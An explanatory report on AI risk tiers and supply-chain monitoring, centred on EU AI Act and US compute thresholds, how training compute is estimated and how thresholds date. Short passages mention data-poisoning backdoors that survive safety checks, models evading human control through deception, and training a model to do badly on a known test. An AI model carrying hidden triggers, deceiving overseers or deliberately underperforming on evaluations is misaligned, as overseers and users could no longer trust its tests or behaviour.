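# Risk tiers for large AI models and monitoring across their supply chain

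## What risk tiers and supply-chain monitoring are

A risk tier is a class of AI models, developers or uses to which a rule attaches the same duties, with heavier duties for higher tiers. A company that trains one of the most capable models may have to test it for dangerous abilities and report accidents, while a small firm with a modest model may have to do little more than give the regulator some documentation. Supply-chain monitoring is the collection of information on a model at every stage, from its training data to the products and altered versions that other people make from it. Governments endorsed the idea of tiers in general terms when they signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The declaration allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group advising the state, cites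 this passage in its chapter on whom a law should cover.

### From training data to end user

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes how developers build a large model in stages. Developers and hired data workers first collect text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the data through a neural network, a mesh of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. Those strengths are the model's "weights", and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train it, which engineers count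 in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

The resulting base model has broad knowledge but needs further work before anyone can sell it. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on chosen examples, and rewards good answers while penalising bad ones. Some developers also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning one model this way, not counting pre-training costs, which it did not report. Developing a leading system from scratch, by contrast, costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

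A model is one part of the system that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. The company that develops a model and puts it on the market is called its provider. The provider can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a programming interface (an API), or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. In either case, other firms, called downstream developers, build products on the model. The provider also keeps updating its own version after release, so the system people use may differ from the one testers examined months earlier.

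*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies links between some 9,700 organisations, using more than 13,000 public documents about 36 large model providers. Chip designers and manufacturers such as NVIDIA and TSMC are furthest upstream. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services rent out computing power, and firms such as Scale AI supply and label data. Application builders, business customers and consumers are downstream of the model providers. Cen and colleagues prefer the word "network" to "chain" because one company often plays several parts, as when a cloud provider also trains models and sells applications, and because data from users flows back upstream to improve the models. Their map leaves out private deals and is densest around the large providers where their search began.

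None of these actors can see the whole supply chain. A cloud company can measure how much computation a customer uses. The provider knows how it trained and tested the model, but if it bought its data from contractors, it may be unable to trace where an error came from. It can observe traffic through an API, but after an open release it may not know who is using the model or for what. The downstream developer knows its own customers and product well but has little knowledge of the underlying model. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 78% of participants in a workshop described their organisation's view of its own AI supply chain as limited or partial. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the accompanying survey, so the figure is weak evidence, though it is what one would expect from firms that rent a model through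 an API. End users also have limited sight of upstream processes, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), although a large business customer has enough influence to press a provider for answers.

These blind spots make AI systems harder to explain and to secure. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a downstream developer that must explain each of its predictions, as a lender might have to explain a refused loan. The developer cannot probe a supplier's model as it could its own, so it has to combine its suppliers' explanations, and the result becomes less trustworthy as more are combined. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre describe how an attacker can plant a hidden trigger in a training dataset, which then passes through the model into an application run by another company. If the attacker plants it during fine-tuning, the model may already have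 passed its safety checks.

The law determines what information a regulator can get about an AI model. In the EU, the regulator is entitled to more than a customer is. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) point out in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, can ask a provider about a model's design, training and energy consumption, while a downstream firm has no right to those details.

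### The parts of a tier

Most tiers contain a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Under American banking law, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important" and gets closer attention from the Federal Reserve. A tier also has to specify what it classifies and what duties follow.

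A chatbot that screens job applicants might run on a model from a large AI company. A rule could classify the model by the computation used to build it or its scores on some test, the company by its revenue, or the use by its effects, since hiring affects people's livelihoods whatever software does it. Rules of these three kinds would put duties on different parties, and more than one can apply at once. EU law combines two of them. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) describes the Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

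Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which is no longer in force, classified models by capability (Federal Register, 2023). Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its provider had added safeguards against such uses.

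The order's reporting duty, however, was based on compute because officials needed a test they could apply at once. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans and security measures, who owned and possessed the weights, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. They did not have to run such tests. Smith and colleagues highlight this difference from the EU, which requires providers in its higher class to carry out evaluations.

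The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would need longer. Officials would therefore have known which sites could produce a model above the 10^26-operation threshold before anyone had trained one there. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

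### Hazard, capability and risk

People often use "capability", "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably in debates on tiers, and much of the disagreement about where to draw a line comes from mixing them up. For a model that is good at finding flaws in software, capability is what the model can do under test, such as break into a given share of practice networks. The hazard is the possible source of harm, in this case that a criminal could use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Risk adds how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk in much the same way, as the "combination" of a harm's probability and severity.

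Invented numbers can illustrate the difference if we treat "combination" as multiplication, the usual simplification. Suppose a successful attack would cost €200 million. While the provider offers the model only to a few vetted security firms, the chance of such an attack in a year is 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is €200,000 a year. If the provider then publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the chance rises to 1 in 50. The expected harm rises twentyfold to €4 million a year, although the model's scores have not changed. Better-defended hospitals would reduce that figure, also without any change in the model.

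A tier that aims to limit risk should, in principle, measure risk, but hardly anyone knows how to do that. A complete risk model would have to cover every route to harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such models extremely difficult to develop and advises starting from a limited set of scenarios. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as a key factor in risk that is easier to evaluate than risk itself, which is largely why AI companies' own safety policies rely on it. Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and it takes no account of how widely or to whom a provider distributes the model. However, developers can calculate it with fairly well-established methods.

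### Why the two tools go together

Regulators use tiers to decide whom to watch and how closely. They need monitoring to find out which tier a model belongs in, and whether it still belongs there a year later. If nobody outside the company collects the facts, the company classifies itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI rule in New York that left regulated firms to decide for themselves whether it covered them. The report attributes widespread "null compliance" to this arrangement, meaning that firms acted as if the rule did not apply to them.

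The other reason is timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips. It can test the model only once the model exists, and it learns the effect on the public only after release. A duty to keep records of training data is of little use if the developer first learns that the duty applies when the product already has millions of users. An early tier therefore has to be based on a rough measure and corrected as more facts emerge. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats compute thresholds in roughly this way, as a useful pre-screen at the training stage that does not govern what happens afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later stages, namely post-training and extra computation at the time of use.

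Monitoring without tiers would also be difficult, because a regulator would have to request full information from everyone. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a proposal from The Future Society, a non-profit organisation working on AI policy, put the number of companies offering generative AI systems in September 2023 at more than 400, and the number offering cutting-edge general-purpose models at about 10. An office with a few dozen specialists can study ten companies in depth, but not four hundred.

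Even with both risk tiers and monitoring, a dangerous model can stay in the lower tier indefinitely if regulators monitor only the upper tier, because nobody gathers the evidence that would move it up. Regulators therefore need some information about lower-tier models, either from light reporting duties for everyone or from outsiders who can raise an alarm. EU law takes the second approach by letting a scientific panel alert the Commission to a model that the compute threshold misses.

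### Where model tiers came from

The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people would use them for, from prohibited practices through high-risk systems down to those with minimal risk. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, and a model that could write poetry, computer code and medical advice had no obvious place among the risk classes. The Council, which represents the member states, added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022 (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*). ChatGPT had appeared a few days earlier, and its popularity took EU legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). By June 2023 the Parliament wanted a layered set of rules for such models.

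The Future Society published its scheme that September, while the negotiations were under way. It had three tiers: generative AI systems at the bottom, then "Type-I" general-purpose models, then "Type-II" models at the cutting edge, whose providers would have to meet the full list of requirements. The scheme divided models by how general their capabilities were. The Future Society chose training compute as a proxy for generality until someone found a better measure, because companies already track compute as a major cost and can predict it. The American order, issued a month later, also used compute as a proxy for capability. In December 2023 the EU's negotiators agreed on a separate, stricter class for models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act now presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure.

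The American tier ended on January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) reported the revocation to Congress that March. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted for the most powerful models. China has its own graded risk levels.

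Rules and proposals of this kind use one or more of four criteria. The criteria differ in what someone has to measure and in how early the result is known, which matters just as much to anyone writing a duty.

| Criterion | What the rule measures | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total FLOP spent on training the model | Before training as an estimate; exactly once training ends |
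| Tested capability | Results on tests of particular abilities, such as cyberattack or biology | After training, when there is a model to test |
| Developer size | The company's revenue or number of employees | Before training, from the company's own records |
| Use and number of users | The purpose the model serves, and how many people or businesses rely on it | Intended purpose at release; actual use and user numbers only afterwards |

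## Tiers set by training compute

Of the four criteria, only training compute both describes the model itself and can be calculated before the model exists. It is a total number of operations, whereas chip makers advertise operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the first full defence of such thresholds, gives the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. In a week at that rate, it would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25, where the EU's higher tier begins.

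### Two ways to estimate it

A developer can estimate the total from the model's design or from the machines that train it. The design-based estimate needs the number of parameters (another name for the weights) and the number of tokens, the fragments of words into which software cuts the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its short title with Heim and Koessler's paper. For each token, the network first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six. The formula leaves out some of the computation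 that relates distant parts of a text to each other, but this adds little unless most of the training examples are very long.

The hardware-based estimate needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they actually reach. In language model training it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data or for the results of earlier calculations.

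Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute, by the design-based formula, is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer has 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of NVIDIA's H100, and achieves 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and finishes in about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days. A regulator who knew only the number of chips and the training time would have to guess the utilisation. Guesses between 20% and 60% give totals between 1.8 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a wide range but entirely above the EU's threshold.

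A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the same cluster would deliver in about eleven days. This is below the threshold, but the model would cross it if the developer used about 24 trillion tokens.

The larger model resembles Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100 chips. For Llama, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, according to Erben and colleagues. Design-based and hardware-based estimates agree less closely, differing by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. Erben and colleagues therefore propose requiring providers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

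The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin is generous near the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25.

### What has to be counted

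It is harder to decide which computation to include in the total. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory paragraph in its preamble) mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training, on the grounds that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often for anyone to keep re-measuring it. The share added after pre-training can now be much larger. DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training, and Erben and colleagues admit that they would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

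The European Commission, by contrast, says in its guidelines that providers should count all computation that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions, when deciding whether the model falls in the systemic-risk tier. To decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, the Commission counts only the computation that directly changes the parameters.

This choice matters a lot in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice games depended on the model's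 state at the time and would have been of little use for training another model.

They apply the same test to synthetic data, which is training material generated by an AI model, and conclude that most of it should not count. A developer can store such data, sell it or use it for several models, much like text written by people, and an auditor may be unable to tell which model produced it. The European Commission nevertheless counts the computation used to generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count the computation for all 100. A company that makes its own data can therefore have a higher total than a competitor that downloads similar data.

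Both documents leave out of a model's compute total any experiments that taught the engineers something but did not feed into the final model. The guidelines also leave out the computation used to train the larger "parent" model in distillation. This is a substantial gap in a rule meant to track capability, since some of the smaller model's capability comes from that computation.

When a developer merges several models by combining their weights, the method of counting compute can determine whether the result falls above or below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with 5 × 10^23 each, and merges them. The total is 9 × 10^24 if the shared base is counted once, but 1.7 × 10^25 if the full history of each version is added up, which counts the base twice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base once because merged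 models do not gain capability in proportion to their combined training compute. The guidelines require providers to include the compute behind the merged weights but do not address a shared base.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. Erben and colleagues would count only the active parameters, because the others add no computation. If a hypothetical model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 5.4 × 10^25 if all its parameters were counted. The count is harder to settle when a developer assembles such a model from ten existing ones, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines' rule on reusing existing weights suggests using the sum, 10^26, whereas Erben and colleagues would use the largest single component, 10^25. They concede that a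 developer could hide computation this way but found no evidence that anyone does.

### The EU rule, step by step

The EU's classification starts with general-purpose models, well below the systemic-risk tier. The AI Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission added an indicative test that developers can check. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based the compute figure on eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

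The definition takes precedence when it conflicts with the compute threshold. A model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if it can competently do many different things. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

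Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The legal test is capability, and compute is evidence of it. The European Commission interprets "most advanced" as a standard that rises as models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

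Under Article 52 the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the line or the provider learns that it will. The guidelines expect providers to make an estimate before the main pre-training run starts. A provider whose estimate falls below 10^25 has to keep counting, including after release, because the Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's life. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, sells it for six months and then adds another 2 × 10^24 of training, the model enters the higher tier while already in use. (Different rules apply when another company makes the changes.)

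When a company "knows" is debatable. Erben and colleagues describe how its certainty grows as it plans the data centre up to a year ahead, runs small-scale experiments, and commits chips and money shortly before training. They favour notification at this last stage, when the estimate is reliable but the company has not yet used most of the computation.

The provider can contest the classification when it notifies the European Commission. It bears the burden of proving that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks. It can cite, for example, actual or forecast benchmark scores that place the model behind the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, so a model that could help with a cyberattack stays in the tier even if the provider has trained it to refuse. This fits a rule that classifies models by capability and addresses risk through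 the duties that follow. Those duties also apply while the Commission reviews the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the model leaves the tier, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model without relying on the compute presumption, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of this part of the Act, lists the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can also designate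 the model and fine the provider.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to trade-secret protection. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model by decision. The Commission's guidance page for companies, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, listed no designated models as of April 2026, but it is not the official list.

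A provider whose model is in the systemic-risk tier has these duties on top of the general ones:

- notify the Commission;
- evaluate the model, including for dangerous capabilities;
- assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against cyberattack and theft.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

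The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or add other indicators, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require amending the Act itself. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals cite late technical standards for high-risk systems and higher compliance costs than expected. The European Commission's published answers to questions about the Act summarise the proposal behind the amendment. They describe changes affecting high-risk systems, smaller companies and the AI Office's powers, but none to how the Act classifies general-purpose models.

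### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for a first test of which models deserve attention. Erben and colleagues reach a similar view for the EU, but Heim is an author of both works, so they don't independently confirm each other. The argument depends on several claims about training compute, some much better supported than others.

A developer can know how much compute a conventional training run will use before it ends, because the developer has to budget for it. This gives a regulator time to ask about security before there are any weights to steal. It is less true if companies update their models continuously, or keep adding post-training to an old base model, because compute then accumulates without an obvious moment of decision. Even with early notice, the regulator knows which project to watch but little about what the resulting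 model will be able to do.

Compute is also easy to measure. The calculation takes minutes, and a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on chips keeps track of how it uses them. Even the hardware failures that interrupted Llama 3's training about every three hours reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%, according to Erben and colleagues. They estimate that the two methods usually differ by no more than a factor of two. But adding up the components of a mixture-of-experts model instead of taking the largest can change the answer tenfold. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the legal definition, and a regulator can reduce it by writing clearer rules.

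Outsiders can in principle check a model's training compute, because a cloud company can measure a customer's computation without seeing its data or model design. Checking capability requires access to the model. In practice, compute is harder to check if the cloud company belongs to the same firm as the developer, or if the developer splits its work between several clouds. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and that the Commission would need other governments' help to obtain their records. For the EU, the possibility of outside checks is therefore more a reason to build a system for them than a current benefit.

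The most important and most contested claim is that compute tracks capability. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The link to prediction error has the best support. In data on 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, larger training runs are clearly associated with lower error. Compute only weakly predicts average scores over many tasks, and it is unreliable for any single task. This is a problem for regulators, who often worry about a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen.

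Small models can also improve substantially with little extra compute. On a standard test of school mathematics, developers once needed models with about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on synthetic data, using about 2% of its original training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. At the low end of that range, the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model would perform like one trained with 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP, while its official total would stay close to 6.3 × 10^24.

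They reply that developers can apply the same techniques to larger models, which therefore stay ahead. This is plausible, and smaller models do seem to lack the larger ones' flexibility across subjects. But the reply supports only the claim that, among models built at about the same time, those trained with far more compute are usually the most capable. It does not show that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to any fixed level of danger. Erben and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

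Extra computation at the time of use complicates even the ranking. A smaller model can do better if it generates many answers and selects the best, or reasons at length before it replies, and its training total doesn't include this computation. Erben and colleagues consider such techniques outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers, unless the developer uses them during training. Excluding them is a reasonable way to keep the measure simple, but the measure then misses some of the finished product's capability. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense at all for biological design tools, which are specialised models. They note that these tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more to what the tools can do.

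A related claim is that the rule is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Benchmark scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. Distillation is an exception under the EU's counting rules, which leave out the compute used to train the parent model.

Finally, compute thresholds are supposed to spare small firms, because large training runs are expensive. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These figures exclude staff and experiments, and they assume a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic. At that price the invented 400-billion-parameter model, which uses 25 million chip-hours, would cost $45 million and the 70-billion-parameter one about $8 million.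 Few small businesses or university groups could pay for the larger run, but a well-funded start-up could, and falling prices make such runs affordable to more developers each year. The threshold also exempts a very rich company if its model is small enough, because it depends on the size of the project rather than the size of the firm.

Because of these weaknesses, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter. They think a crude measure should trigger cheap and reversible duties, such as notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which safeguards a provider needs. They compare this to the American practice of screening a contaminated site by the concentration of pollutants before studying the danger in detail. Executive Order 14110 fitted this approach well, since it mainly required companies to report. The EU attaches heavier duties to its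 threshold, including the duty to reduce risks, and relies on codes of practice and the right to rebut the presumption to adjust them. The right to rebut helps little at the start because the Commission wants notice before training, when, as Erben and colleagues point out, a provider has no model with which to prove its case. The duties then continue until the Commission accepts the provider's rebuttal.

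## How a compute threshold goes out of date and how it can be revised

The EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Since then, AI companies have trained larger models, so more models exceed the threshold, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. Companies have also learned to get more out of each unit of compute, so models below the threshold can do what only models above it could do before.

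These two errors call for opposite corrections. The largest training runs have grown about four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, according to Kumar and Manning (2025) in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Suppose they grow fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a regulator would have to raise a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 10^25 × 5^3, or about 1.3 × 10^27, to keep covering only the leading models, or lower it to 10^25 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23, to cover every model with the ability that once required 10^25 FLOP. These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so anyone who proposes to update the threshold has to say which error they want to fix.

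### How many models are above it

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, lists 33 models from 12 developers that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). The newest entries date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for late 2026, and the list omits later models such as the GPT-5 and GPT-6 models.

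The count is also uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's total compute, the group often estimates it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but cannot rule out. Regulators should be able to count more accurately, because EU law requires providers to notify them when a model reaches the threshold, but outsiders have little information for checking the official list.

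Kumar and Manning forecast how the count will grow up to 2028. They assume the total compute available for all AI work grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in past training compute and a more detailed forecast of 3.4-fold, which they give three times the weight. They assign 40% of the total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Then they divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90% of the training compute. They guess that the largest model will use between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions to get a median and a range that covers 90% of the results.

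| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

So far the forecast for 10^25 has held up reasonably well. The method gives 23 models for the end of 2024, when Epoch AI's data had 24, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI's list had already passed the lower end of the range forecast for the end of that year. The forecast for 10^26 looks less secure, since the list had only two models by mid-2025 and the year-end range was 3 to 11. The list stops at mid-2025, so neither year-end forecast has been properly tested. OpenAI later used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training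 a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. This counts against simple extrapolation at the highest levels of compute, although Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. This forecast and Kumar and Manning's extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. The database covers only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or cost over $1 million to train, so it misses some that a law would cover. It also counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one. However, it may include some models that never go on sale in the EU.

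### The same ability for less compute

A count of models above the threshold leaves out capable models below it. To estimate how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls, researchers pick a benchmark score and track the smallest amount of training compute with which any model has reached it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, took about as much compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, estimates from this and similar comparisons that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to five each year.

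If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP takes 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. The last figure is in the range of the small models from which the European Commission derived its test for whether a model is general-purpose.

Threefold a year is near the bottom of the published estimates. Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, gives a main estimate of sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. It measures how quickly later models match an ability that someone has already reached. The table applies these rates to an ability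 that initially required 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3-fold | The example above | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10^22 FLOP |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

More recent work has not narrowed the range. Tadepalli (October 2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

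The estimates vary so much because few developers publish their training compute, and a trend line through a handful of models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that rate for a year would give a 5^12-fold improvement, or more than 200 million. Statistical models avoid such results but depend on their own assumptions. One that Ho helped to build assumes that every company's methods are equally good at any given date, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Progress also looks faster than it is if companies tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

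Even if the rate were known, it might not apply equally to large and small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When the results are extrapolated to 10^23, most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 comes from the move to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as the training run grows. If that is right, small developers benefit less than the headline rates imply, and it will take longer than the table suggests for capable small models to fall below a threshold. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

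Ho also attributes much of the gain to better training data, which small models can use too. On balance, the evidence supports a fall of several-fold a year, but not a much more precise estimate. A regulator could not responsibly write any one of these rates into law as a schedule for lowering the threshold. But *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. If the trend continued far enough, such training would fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, and eventually perhaps on a single consumer chip. Compute thresholds would then stop working altogether.

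### Capability that the total leaves out

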